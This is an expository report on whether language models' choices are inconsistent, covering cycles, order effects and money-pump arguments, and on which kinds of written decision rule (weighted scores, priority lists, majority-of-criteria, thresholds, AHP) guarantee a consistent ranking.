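# Whether writing down a decision rule makes an inconsistent AI model's choices consistent

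## What inconsistent choice is and how a written rule could reduce it

A language model chooses inconsistently when no single ranking of the options could have produced all its choices. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, did this when Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, gave it dilemmas from the Moral Machine. In these dilemmas, a driverless car must kill one of two people, and the respondent picks the victim. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. These choices form a cycle, so no single ranking of the three people fits them all.

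One proposed remedy is for the model to write down once how it will compare options, then consult that text whenever it chooses. The rule can be a priority list, which ranks criteria so that a lower one counts only when the options tie on every higher one, or a rubric, which lists criteria with or without weights. How much a rule could help depends on what consistency requires and what causes the inconsistency.

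### Conditions on consistent choice

*Preferences* (2006), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a preference as an agent's comparative evaluation, such as preferring X to Y. Whether language models make such evaluations is an open question, and researchers mostly use a weaker, behavioural notion. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023), Bales treats a preference as a disposition to choose X when both X and Y are on offer. Chawla and colleagues claim only that a model's choices look as if orderings had generated them. This is enough to state the conditions, because they concern patterns of choice.

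Completeness requires that, for any two options X and Y, the agent finds X at least as good as Y, Y at least as good as X, or both (in which case it is indifferent). Being unable to rank two options is different from being indifferent between them. Someone may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, yet not regard the two as equally bad. Experiments usually force language models to answer, which hides such gaps in their preferences. Models often refuse to choose in hard ethical cases, as Chawla and colleagues note, or announce that they are picking at random.

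Transitivity requires that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. For a finite set of options, completeness and transitivity together mean that each option can be given a number so that the agent never chooses an option with a lower number over one with a higher number. No such numbering is possible if the agent's choices form a cycle. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, imagine a model that compares three military targets. Striking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, striking the second would destroy allies' tanks, and striking the third would ruin a religious site. The model judges the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third and the third worse than the first. It gives a respectable moral reason each time, so someone who read the explanations one by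 one would find nothing wrong.

The remaining two conditions rule out context dependence, meaning choices that change with the order, labels or wording of the options. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) defines a coherent preference as an ordering that stays the same when the framing or the method of asking changes. The plainest failure is treating identical options differently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often give identical investment portfolios different weights when their labels or positions change.

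A choice between two options also should not change when a third is added. *Rationality*, a chapter of an online text on behavioural economics, gives the example of a diner who orders fish rather than chicken. She should not switch to chicken when she learns that there is also a vegetarian dish. An experiment that only shows two options at a time cannot detect this kind of inconsistency.

### The money pump

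The best-known argument that cyclic preferences are a defect goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a stamp collector who walks into a shop with stamp A. She prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents each time she can swap a stamp for one she prefers.

1. The dealer offers C for A and 10 cents. She accepts.
2. He offers B for C and 10 cents. She accepts.
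3. He offers A for B and 10 cents. She accepts.

She now has the stamp she started with and 30 cents less, and her preferences give her no reason to refuse a fourth trade. The argument assumes that she can combine stamps with money, and that however much she has already paid, there is still some amount she would pay for each swap. Neither assumption obviously applies to a language model that only answers questions, because it has no money. If it trades on a user's behalf, the user bears the loss.

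A collector who knows the whole sequence of offers in advance can also protect herself. She would accept the third offer, since she would rather pay a little for A than keep B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A and less money, and she prefers C to that. So she makes the first trade, refuses the second and keeps C. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), concedes that foresight blocks the standard money pump, then rearranges the offers. The dealer first proposes that she pay 10 cents to keep A, with no further trades. If she refuses, he will offer her B for A at no charge, and if she refuses that too, C for A at no charge. Reasoning backwards, she sees that she would take C at the last offer. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first offer is then a choice between B and keeping A for 10 cents, and she prefers to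 pay. She could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Gustafsson also rejects the reply that an agent could escape exploitation by making a plan and sticking to it. That reply is still somewhat relevant to language models, because a written rule can serve as a plan. If the collector followed the rule "Refuse every offer", she would keep her money but her preferences would still be cyclic, so resistance to exploitation is weak evidence of a consistent order.

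### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro applied this kind of reasoning to machines. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in 2008, he argued that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he described an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. It drives in circles, using time and energy without becoming better off by its own preferences. Business rivals and natural selection remove such flaws, but only the ones that a competitor currently exploits. A system that can inspect and alter itself has reason to look for every possible vulnerability and remove it, provided the repair does not take too many resources.

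The case for making goals explicit is that such a system will foresee that its later versions will also modify themselves. Those changes will serve its present goals only if it has stated the goals clearly and protected the statement. Otherwise, in Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books might end up burning them because of a mutation or a malicious suggestion.

Critics accept much of the mathematics but question the prediction. Under the theorem behind it, agents whose preferences over gambles satisfy certain axioms, including completeness and transitivity, behave as if they maximised the probability-weighted average of some utility. *AI prediction case study 5* objects that this does not directly imply that a system will be driven to become such an agent. Bales reconstructs the argument premise by premise and finds that it fails as stated, because nobody has produced a money pump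 against violations of continuity, an axiom about trading a sure outcome for a gamble. He grants that the literature does supply exploitability arguments for transitivity, so this gap does little to defend cyclic preferences. For this report's purposes, the weaker step is the inference that an agent will repair a pattern of choice because the pattern can leave it worse off.

*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) reports an experiment on that step. It had a language model choose between pairs of resources in a problem with a clear objective, searched the choices for cycles, and then asked the model whether it wanted to modify its preferences to remove each one. Saying yes does not change whatever produced the cycle, and neither does writing a rule. Omohundro's machine edits whatever drives its choices, whereas a language model that writes a rule adds text that it must later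 read and follow.

### Three sources of inconsistency

Random error is the simplest source. Language models usually draw their answers from a probability distribution, so one question can receive different answers on different occasions. Suppose the model has a true order, A then B then C, and that each of the three pairwise choices goes wrong independently with probability *e*. Of the eight possible patterns of choice, two are cycles:

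- A over B, B over C, C over A needs one error (on the pair A and C) and has probability *e*(1 − *e*)².
- B over A, C over B, A over C needs two errors and has probability *e*²(1 − *e*).

The sum is *e*(1 − *e*)[(1 − *e*) + *e*], which simplifies to *e*(1 − *e*). An error rate of 0.2 therefore gives a cycle 16% of the time, and a rate of 0.1 gives one 9% of the time. The maximum is 25%, at *e* = 0.5, when the model chooses at random.

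Most errors leave no cycle behind. At *e* = 0.2 all three choices come out right 51% of the time, so in the remaining 33% the model produces a perfectly transitive order that is not its own. Counting cycles thus understates random error by a good deal. Repetition reduces it: if the model answers each question three times and the majority counts, an error rate of 0.2 falls to about 0.10 and the chance of a cycle to about 9%. (A single *e* for all pairs is a simplification. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) cites earlier work which found cycles more common among items of similar quality.)

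Sensitivity to order or wording, by contrast, does not average out with repetition. When shown A and B, then B and C, then C and A, a model that always picks the first option will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. The bias can also leave choices transitive, in which case a search for cycles in one layout would not detect it. Wasson and colleagues asked models which of two moral violations was worse, then swapped the order within each pair. In one set of vignettes, the choices of xAI's model Grok gave a transitive ranking of seven kinds of violation both times, but the rankings were nearly opposite: emotional harm rose from sixth place to first, and violations of sanctity fell from second to seventh.

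The third source of inconsistency is a shift of criteria from case to case. Gustafsson describes an academic with three job offers: a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. She prefers the full professorship to the associate one, and the associate to the assistant, because in each case the more prestigious post costs her only $500. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays $1,000 more. Her preferences form a cycle because prestige decides the first two comparisons and money decides the third. She hasn't made a slip, and rewording the offers would not remove the cycle.

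A model's criteria can also shift from one answer to the next, even on the same pair. If a model followed the orders ABC, BCA and CAB equally often, it would choose A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with one model instead of many voters. Chawla and colleagues propose a similar explanation for the models they tested. Random noise around one ordering could not account for the inconsistencies they measured, and a mixture of orderings often predicted the choices better. The inconsistencies persisted when they held wording and presentation order fixed.

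That makes random error and layout poor explanations for the pattern that GPT-OSS's cycle belongs to. The researchers name three explanations: a mixture of transitive orders, comparison on several dimensions, and correlated noise. The evidence does not establish that the mixture is the correct one. Wasson and colleagues tested five other models for such a mixture and found that most sets of choices did not fit one.

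### What each step of the remedy could change

The remedy has four steps: the model writes the rule, the system around it stores the text, something retrieves the text when a choice comes up, and the model applies it.

Writing down a rule mainly helps when inconsistency comes from shifting criteria. Suppose the academic adopts a priority list on which rank comes first and salary counts only between posts of equal rank. She now prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate to the assistant, and the full to the assistant. This removes the cycle by reversing the one choice she used to make on salary. The list works because it includes a trade-off rule, which settles which option wins when criteria conflict. A bare list of "prestige" and "salary" would not settle that. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) makes the same point about evaluators in general: if a rubric names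 criteria but no trade-offs, a sound evaluator has to withhold a strict verdict when the criteria conflict. Some trade-off rules don't help, however clear and stable they are. For example, "rank decides unless the salaries differ by $1,000 or more" reproduces her cycle.

The rule is itself a language model's output, so chance and the wording of the request can affect which rule the model writes. But an error in the rule is made once and applies to every pair, whereas the formula for cycles assumed that errors occur separately for each pair. If the rule produces an order at all, that order is consistent, though it may be wrong.

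Storing the rule lets the model write it once and reuse it. If the model wrote a new rule for every choice, random error and shifting criteria would make the rules themselves vary. Retrieving the stored rule gives every choice the same starting text, which could reduce the effect of incidental wording. But retrieval can also make choices less consistent if the rule appears for some choices and not others, or in a shortened form, because its presence then becomes another part of the context that affects the choice.

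A written rule could reduce random error and order effects when the model applies it. The model may make fewer errors on a narrow question such as "Which post has the higher rank?" than on "Which job is better?" If it assesses each option separately before comparing the results, neither option comes first during the assessment. However, the same model has to interpret the criteria, and chance and position can influence that interpretation as they influenced the original choice. Random error and order effects also have easier remedies that need no rule: asking several times and asking in both orders. A written rule is more useful against shifting criteria, which neither remedy removes.

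### Judging texts and choosing for oneself

Most experiments with written rules use judge models, which are language models that score or compare texts, usually other models' answers. A judge model is a convenient substitute for a model that chooses between outcomes for itself, because researchers can run thousands of comparisons and often know the correct verdict. The same formal conditions apply to both, so a cycle in a judge's ranking of essays is inconsistent in the same way as a cycle in a model's preferences among jobs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logic of "better than" appears to be the same whether the phrase expresses someone's wishes or an impersonal assessment.

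Judging answers is different from choosing between outcomes, though. A judge model usually applies a standard that somebody else supplies, and its verdict can be wrong by that standard. A model that picks an outcome for itself has no such external check, so a rule it writes would have to supply the standard as well as apply it. The errors may differ too. *Can LLMs Rank?* lists biases towards longer texts and towards the judge's own writing among the known faults of judge models, and neither has an obvious counterpart when the options are two short descriptions of what will happen. A rubric that stops a judge from rewarding length may therefore not improve a model's choices between outcomes.

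Several of the experiments above fall between the two. In the Moral Machine dilemmas and the comparisons of moral violations, the model assesses events rather than prose, but it has no stake in them. The choice between resources in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* comes closer to giving it one, since the model is asked which resource it would rather have for a task of its own. But the model doesn't receive anything, and its preference may reflect what the assigned task requires.

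## How inconsistent current models' choices are

Published measurements of the consistency of language models' choices differ, and much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted as a failure and how hard the choices were. In one experiment, 40% of the sets of choices did not fit any ranking. In another, a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted 94% of the rest.

### Trade-offs between moral values

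Wasson and colleagues' study of moral violations, in which Grok's ranking nearly reversed, tested directly whether a ranking exists. Each option was a one-sentence scene that violated one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority or sanctity. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Grok 4.1 Fast all 21 possible pairs of principles at six levels of severity and in both orders, which produced 60 sets of 21 choices.

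The models had to answer "1" or "2", and the researchers recorded the probability each model assigned to each digit. A set fits a single ranking if, in every pair, the model gives at least 50% probability to the violation that ranks as worse. Thirty-six of the 60 sets did, whereas a set of 21 choices made by coin flips would fit a ranking only about once in 400 times. At a 90% threshold, only 8 sets passed, 6 of them from GPT-5.2. Nine of DeepSeek's 12 sets fitted a ranking at the lower threshold and none at the higher one. Its rankings depend partly on slight preferences, so someone who asked it each question once could easily get answers that don't fit them.

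Reversing the order of the two scenes had a larger effect. It changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. Three of the four stable combinations were from GPT-5.2 and the other was from DeepSeek. In eight of the 30, a ranking fitted the choices in one order but not the other. A ranking that changes with severity might be defensible, because the scenes themselves differ, but it is hard to defend a change caused only by swapping the same two scenes.

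Some structure persisted, with physical harm coming first or second in 28 of the 36 rankings. However, human raters had scored the physical-harm scenes as more severe than the loyalty scenes at every level, so the models may have been responding to severity rather than to the principle. If so, a priority list of principles would misdescribe what drove the choices.

The researchers then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for each pair of principles, as many evaluations of AI morality do. After averaging, four of the five models each fitted a single ranking. The four rankings were almost identical, with physical harm worst and loyalty least bad. Most human participants in an earlier study had put the same two principles at the extremes. But the averaged rankings matched none of the individual sets that went into them.

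An invented example with three violations and two sets shows how this can happen:

| | A worse than B | B worse than C | A worse than C | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set 1 | 90% | 90% | 30% | Cycle |
| Set 2 | 40% | 60% | 90% | B, A, C |
| Average | 65% | 75% | 60% | A, B, C |

Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options is reasonable if the model merely leans towards whichever comes first, because the lean cancels out. But a user sees only one order, so the lean can still affect the answer they get. A written priority list copied from such an average would also overturn at least one majority choice in every set.

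### More than noise around one ranking

Chawla and colleagues used a more demanding condition, strong stochastic transitivity, which concerns how often a model makes each choice. If a model chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the condition requires it to choose A over C at least 80% of the time, the larger of the two figures. This is because A should beat C by a wider margin than it beats B, since C ranks lower. A model that chooses A over C only 60% of the time violates the condition without producing a cycle.

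Seven open-weight models compared every pair from a set of 50 items in each of four tasks. They judged which of two jokes was funnier, whom a driverless car should sacrifice, which US city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. For each group of three items, the researchers measured how far the percentage for the third pair fell below the minimum required for consistency, then averaged the shortfalls.

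Some shortfall will appear by chance in any finite sample. To find out how much, the researchers simulated a chooser that gives each item one score and picks between two items with a probability that depends only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the shape of that relationship to the data. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. With wording and order fixed, the violations were significant in every combination.

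The models were inconsistent on factual tasks as well as on questions of value. On city populations, they also produced more violations than might be expected from a model that was unsure of the figures and made errors scattered around the true order.

This doesn't rule out every explanation based on a single ranking, because the simulated chooser is equally noisy about all items. A model might rank A above B above C but assess C very differently from one answer to the next. It might then choose A over B 92% of the time, B over C 63% and A over C 74%. Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to choose A over C at least 92% of the time, so the model violates it despite having one ranking and no cycle. Noise of this kind could account for some of the violations, but not for a majority cycle like GPT-OSS's choices among the athlete, the executive and the old woman.

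The researchers explain the inconsistency as a mixture of orderings, which fits some models better than others. On the Moral Machine dilemmas, their method found the equivalent of almost four orderings in GPT-OSS 20B but only one in Google's Gemma 4 31B. Gemma's choices still violated the condition, so a mixture can't fully explain the violations. A written rule also wouldn't help Gemma by picking one ordering from several, since the method found only one.

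### Prices that do not add up

A model can also be consistent about which option is better but not about how much better it is. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. They gave six models a short description of what a user wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel. They then asked for the most the user would pay for an item, and how much the price of one offer would have to change before the user was indifferent between it and another offer.

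The two answers should agree. Suppose a model says the user would pay up to $400 for flight X, on sale at $300, and up to $500 for flight Y, on sale at $350. The user gains $100 of value from X and $150 from Y, so Y could cost $50 more before the two were equally good. If the model gives any other figure when asked about the pair, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. (This assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user whichever item they buy.)

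The researchers asked each of 300 questions 15 times and averaged the answers, so random error explains little of what they found. They divided the questions into nine groups by product and user description. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, failed in all nine, and the sixth, Qwen 3.6 27B, failed in four. Even the best-fitting values left typical errors of 2% to 6% of the listed price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels.

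Reversals, where the two kinds of question clearly favoured opposite offers, were much rarer. They ranged from 1 of 48 comparisons for GPT-5.5 to 6 of 48 for Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the disagreement would therefore not change how a model ranks the offers. It would matter if a written rule contained exchange rates, such as how many dollars an hour of travel is worth, because the rate could depend on how someone asked for it. However, the models were estimating a user's preferences, and their own choices might be more or less stable.

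### Judge models

Much of the evidence on judge models comes from leaderboards. AlpacaEval, an automatic benchmark for chat models, has a judge compare each model's answers with those of one baseline model. This works only if the judge is transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) found that judges were not transitive and that the leaderboard's order changed with the choice of baseline. They then compared every model with every other and fitted one set of scores to the results. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, slightly, from 95.0% to 96.4%, but did not make the judge itself more consistent.

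Cycle rates can look small or large depending on whether they are counted per triple or per document. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) gave four judges eight machine-written summaries of each of 30 documents from SummEval, a standard dataset for summarisation. The judges compared each pair of summaries three times on each of four criteria. On coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of the possible triples of summaries formed a cycle, depending on the judge. But across the four criteria, between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle.

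Each document has eight summaries, which make 56 triples, so a rate of 0.8% means about one cycle for every two documents, and 4.1% means more than two per document. The cycles were unevenly spread across documents. On its worst document, Mistral Small 3.1 produced cycles in 17 of the 56 triples, slightly more than random choices would produce. The judges in this study are older models, including GPT-4o mini, and newer ones may do better.

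Gupta and Kumar also tried removing the cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible. Overall, the resulting rankings were no closer to human rankings than those from a simple count of wins. It is therefore easy to make a judge's verdicts consistent afterwards, but doing so does not by itself make them better.

Models are also much less consistent when the options are close. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, asked six small models to judge which of two school texts was easier to understand, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-5.4 mini picked the same text both times in 96% of the pairs that teachers had rated furthest apart, but in only 66% of the closest pairs. Other work they review supports this, including the SAGE benchmark, on which even the best judges fail on about a quarter of difficult cases.

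Brocai and Becker counted a verdict as a tie if it flipped with the order of the options. With this rule, strict cycles almost disappeared. The remaining inconsistencies were mostly cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. These cases violate the textbook definition of transitivity, which applies to indifference too. They are also what one would expect from a judge that cannot detect small differences, because two undetectable differences can add up to a detectable one. Forcing the judge to pick a winner in every pair turns some of these ties into cycles.

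This should carry over to a model that chooses for itself, because any chooser has more trouble with nearly equal options. Inconsistency among such options also does less harm, since a cycle among three almost equally good jobs leaves the chooser only slightly worse off, while a cycle among very different jobs could leave it much worse off.

### Why other tests find consistent models

The 94% figure comes from *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models choose between outcomes such as saving people of different nationalities or adopting different policies. For each model and domain, they fitted a ranking to some of the choices and used it to predict the others. Accuracy ranged from 89% to 100%.

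That result is compatible with frequent failures on a stricter test. Suppose a model follows a ranking in 94.4% of pairs, the average that Zhou and Ackerman found, and its errors are independent. The chance that all 21 choices in a set like those of Wasson and colleagues agree with that ranking is 0.944 to the power of 21, or about 30%. The chance that they fit some ranking is higher, because some errors only swap neighbours, and the choices then fit a different ranking.

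Pooling choices raises apparent consistency further. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which uses the same family of models as Zhou and Ackerman, treats a preference as a proportion. It combines each pair's choices over all repetitions and both orders, then checks whether the fitted scores predict which option had the majority. A model that always picked the first option would therefore appear indifferent rather than self-contradictory when the order changes. The method also gives each option its own amount of noise, so it can accommodate some choices that violate strong stochastic transitivity.

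The options probably matter as well. In three of Zhou and Ackerman's four domains, each outcome stated how many people or animals would survive. A model that favours larger numbers can rank many of these pairs consistently without making difficult trade-offs. Wasson and colleagues roughly matched their scenes for severity, which leaves fewer easy pairs.

*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) tested consistency differently, by asking 12 models about each of 50 clinical dilemmas ten times. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable recommendations. The typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases, although a panel of 25 physicians often split. This shows that random error was small, but not whether the models' choices were transitive, because no two dilemmas shared an option. A model that always preferred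 A to B, B to C and C to A would still get a perfect score.

The best evidence on models choosing for themselves is also fairly encouraging. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, a model saw two Quora-style questions, picked one and answered it. More capable models had stronger preferences and produced fewer cycles. But part of that trend may reflect weaker position bias in those models. Several models had a large bias, which would look like noise and create cycles because the researchers randomised the order of the options on each trial.

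### Models that reason before choosing

Wasson and colleagues had to switch reasoning off in every model because they read the choice from the first word of the answer. They leave open whether reasoning would add structure. It could reduce careless errors and order effects, but a model that reasons afresh before each choice may also bring up different considerations each time, as if it wrote a new rule for every case.

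The price study offers some evidence on 2026 models that can reason. GPT-5.5 used hidden reasoning and Claude Opus 4.8 could vary how much it reasoned, yet both failed in all nine groups. Qwen, which ran with reasoning off, failed in the fewest groups, but this doesn't show that turning reasoning off helps. Qwen's errors for flights and hotels were the largest of the six models', and its answers probably varied so much that the test was less able to detect its errors.

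Chawla and colleagues tested seven models on the Moral Machine dilemmas. DeepSeek-R1 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, both trained to reason, needed the most orderings, the equivalent of 4.9 and 3.9 respectively. But the models also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. A cleaner experiment would give one model the same pairs with reasoning on and off, and count order reversals and cycles in both conditions.

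## Which written rules guarantee a consistent order

A model that follows its written rule perfectly can choose in cycles, because some rules produce cycles. Whether a rule does this depends on how it combines the criteria. Suppose a model has to choose between three jobs and grades each from 1 to 3 on three criteria, where 3 is best.

| Job | Pay | Interest | Security |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
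| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Each job beats each of the others on at least one criterion, so the order depends entirely on how the rule handles trade-offs. We assume for now that the grades never change and the model makes no mistakes.

### Fixed scores

A fixed-score rule gives each job a single score that does not depend on the other jobs on offer, then chooses the job with the higher score. For example, a rule could weight pay at 0.5, interest at 0.3 and security at 0.2. Job A then scores 2.3, B scores 1.9 and C scores 1.8, so the order is A, B, C.

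A fixed-score rule cannot produce a cycle. If the model chooses A over B and B over C, then A's score is higher than B's, and B's is higher than C's. A's score is therefore higher than C's, so the model must choose A over C. The same reasoning applies to longer chains of choices.

The psychologist Amos Tversky concluded in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) that transitivity holds for any rule that gives each option a value and picks the option with the higher one. The value could be the sum of the grades, their product, the worst grade or even the number of letters in the job title. Fixed scores also keep a third option from changing the choice between two others, because adding D doesn't change A's or B's score.

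With equal weights, all three jobs tie at 6 points. If the model has to pick one job from each pair and tosses a coin each time, its choices will form a cycle one time in four. Writing the jobs down in an arbitrary order and using that order to break every tie prevents this.

### Priority lists

A priority list orders options the way a dictionary orders words. If the list puts pay first, then interest, then security, the order is again A, B, C, because no two of these jobs have the same grade for pay.

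A priority list cannot produce a cycle. Suppose it ranks X above Y and Y above Z, and consider the first criterion on which the three do not all have the same grade. X's grade there must be at least as high as Y's, or the list would rank Y above X. Y's grade must be at least as high as Z's for the same reason. Since the three grades are not all equal, X's is higher than Z's. X and Z tie on every earlier criterion, so the list ranks X above Z.

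The proof relies on exact ties. If X and Y have the same pay grade, and so do Y and Z, then X and Z do too. This doesn't follow if the pay is only roughly the same.

Putting interest first gives the order C, A, B, and putting security first gives B, C, A. Both orders are consistent, but they rank different jobs first, so a model can't choose between them on consistency alone.

### Choosing whatever wins on most criteria

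The rule "choose the job that wins on more criteria" can produce a cycle even when a model applies it correctly every time. For example, if job A beats job B on pay and interest, B beats C on pay and security, and C beats A on interest and security, the rule picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Language models often use this rule when a rubric doesn't say how to trade one criterion off against another.

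This is Condorcet's voting paradox with criteria in place of voters. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, used a similar idea to explain individual choice. He argued that theory predicts cycles when people's preferences rest on many criteria.

Three jobs can be ranked in six different orders on each criterion, so three criteria allow 216 combinations. Only 12 of them, or about 6%, produce a cycle, but that figure is for just three options. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when options vary along several dimensions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. If criteria behave like his voters, a model that applies this rule to a large and finely varied set of options could rank most of them in a single cycle.

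The rule guarantees a consistent order if every criterion is pass/fail. Suppose X passes five criteria and Y passes three, including two that X also passes. X wins on the three criteria that only X passes, and Y wins on the one that only Y passes. They tie on criteria that both pass, so the option with more passes always wins on more criteria. Each option's number of passes is the same in every comparison, so the choices cannot form a cycle.

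With a pass mark of 2, each of the three jobs passes on two criteria, so the cycle becomes a three-way tie. But the pass mark discards information, since A's top grade for pay now counts for no more than B's middling one.

### Thresholds and large differences

Some rules that produce cycles look almost identical to priority lists. One example is a rule for buying headphones: "If the prices differ by more than $10, take the cheaper pair. Otherwise, take the better pair." A shop might have three pairs, priced at $100, $108 and $116, with quality grades of 1, 2 and 3, where 3 is the best.

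- Between $100 and $108, the prices are close, so the buyer takes the better pair, at $108.
- Between $108 and $116, the prices are close again, so the buyer takes the pair at $116.
- Between $100 and $116, the gap is $16, so the buyer takes the pair at $100.

The small gaps add up, as undetectable differences did for the judge models. The salary rule that reproduced the academic's cycle has the same form. *Choice by lexicographic semiorders* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2009) describes the general version, in which the options are compared on each criterion in order, and the first criterion on which they differ by more than a fixed threshold determines the choice.

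Tversky saw why someone might want such a rule. An employer who cares most about intelligence, but knows that IQ scores are unreliable, might hire the more experienced of two candidates when their scores differ by less than 3 points.

He also tested whether people choose this way. He had eight Harvard students, chosen because a preliminary session suggested that they followed a threshold rule, choose repeatedly between five gambles. As the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24, the prize fell from $5 to $4. The students mostly took the larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours and the better odds when they were far apart. Six students' majority choices violated transitivity. In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsider these data and others, and argue that unambiguous evidence of such violations in people is still lacking. Even if they are right,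 the rule itself still produces a cycle.

One student described his threshold rule to Tversky quite accurately. When Tversky asked whether it might lead to intransitive choices, the student replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure." A model that writes a threshold rule could easily make the same mistake. Trying the rule on three evenly spaced options is a better check than rereading it.

Fixed price bands guarantee a consistent order. If $100 to $109 is one band and $110 to $119 is the next, each pair of headphones stays in the same band whatever it is compared with, and the rule becomes an ordinary priority list. The order is then $108, $100, $116. The drawback is that the rule treats $109 and $110 as different but $100 and $109 as equal.

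A threshold rule is an extreme case of a rule that takes the difference between two options on each criterion, converts it into points, and adds up the points. Tversky proved that, with three or more criteria, such a rule guarantees transitivity only if the conversion multiplies each difference by a constant, which makes the rule equivalent to a weighted score. With two criteria, any conversion guarantees transitivity if it is the same for both criteria apart from a change of units.

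"Give large advantages extra weight" is a natural instruction to put in a rubric, but it can produce a cycle even though it takes every criterion into account. Among the three jobs, A leads B by 1 on pay and by 1 on interest but trails by 2 on security. If the rule simply adds these differences, they cancel out (1 + 1 − 2 = 0) and the jobs tie. If it gives large differences extra weight by squaring them and keeping their signs, the total becomes 1 + 1 − 4 = −2, so B beats A. By the same arithmetic, C beats B and A beats C, which is the majority rule's cycle in reverse.

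### Grading options against each other

Another group of rules grades each option relative to the others on offer. The best-known example is the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s for decisions with several criteria. The user compares the options in pairs on each criterion and estimates how many times better one is than the other. The method converts these estimates into shares that sum to 1 for each criterion, multiplies each share by the criterion's weight, and adds up the results for each option.

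With pay, interest and security weighted equally, the rule gives job A 3/5 of the points for pay, 2/3 of those for interest and 1/4 of those for security, and job B gets the rest. A wins with an average of 50.6% to B's 49.4%. Adding an exact copy of A cuts A's shares to 3/8, 2/5 and 1/5, which average 32.5%. The copy also gets 32.5%, so B wins with 35%, although nothing about A or B has changed. Because the copy is as strong as A on pay and interest, A loses the most points on the two criteria where it led.

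This is called rank reversal. Belton and Gear published the first example in 1983, also using a copy, but the added option doesn't have to be a copy. *Relative Priority Shifts and Rank Reversals in AHP* (Schoner, 1991) starts with two options, A and B, that tie, then adds a third that is worse than B on one criterion and equal to it on the other. Nobody should choose the third option, but adding it breaks the tie in A's favour. A now gets 23/60, B gets 21/60 and the third option gets 16/60.

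Relative grading can also cause cycles. If the model compares the three jobs two at a time and recalculates the shares for each pair, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 50.6% to 49.4%. If it compares all three together, they tie.

Saaty thought that the order of options should sometimes change. In *Rank and the Controversy About the Axioms of Utility Theory*, he gives the example of a woman who prefers hat A to hat B until the shop assistant finds a second hat A. She then takes B, because she might meet someone wearing the same hat. Her choice is sensible, but in Saaty's own figures the hats are equally rare at first, and B becomes six times as good on rareness once the copy appears. An assessment has changed, whereas none did in the job example. Schoner accepts reversals when a new option brings information that changes the assessments. He objects to cases such as preferring tennis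 to golf, discovering hiking, rating it exactly the same as tennis on every criterion, and then playing golf.

One proposed repair divides every grade by the best grade on that criterion, so that the best option always gets 1. This helps only if the best option on each criterion stays the same. Holder (1990), in *Some Comments on the Analytic Hierarchy Process*, re-examined a published comparison of three computer operating systems for British Airways. The comparison had used this repair and put DB2 narrowly ahead of TPF. When he removed the third system, which had come last overall but was best on some criteria, TPF moved ahead of DB2 by 0.68 to 0.62.

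Grading each option against fixed standards prevents rank reversal, as both Saaty and Schoner accept. Schoner gives the example of a committee that ranks university applicants. Applications that arrive on the second day can change the order of those from the first day if the committee grades applicants against each other, but not if it uses fixed standards. A rubric for a language model should therefore describe what earns a 10, rather than ask the model to give 10 to the best option and 1 to the worst.

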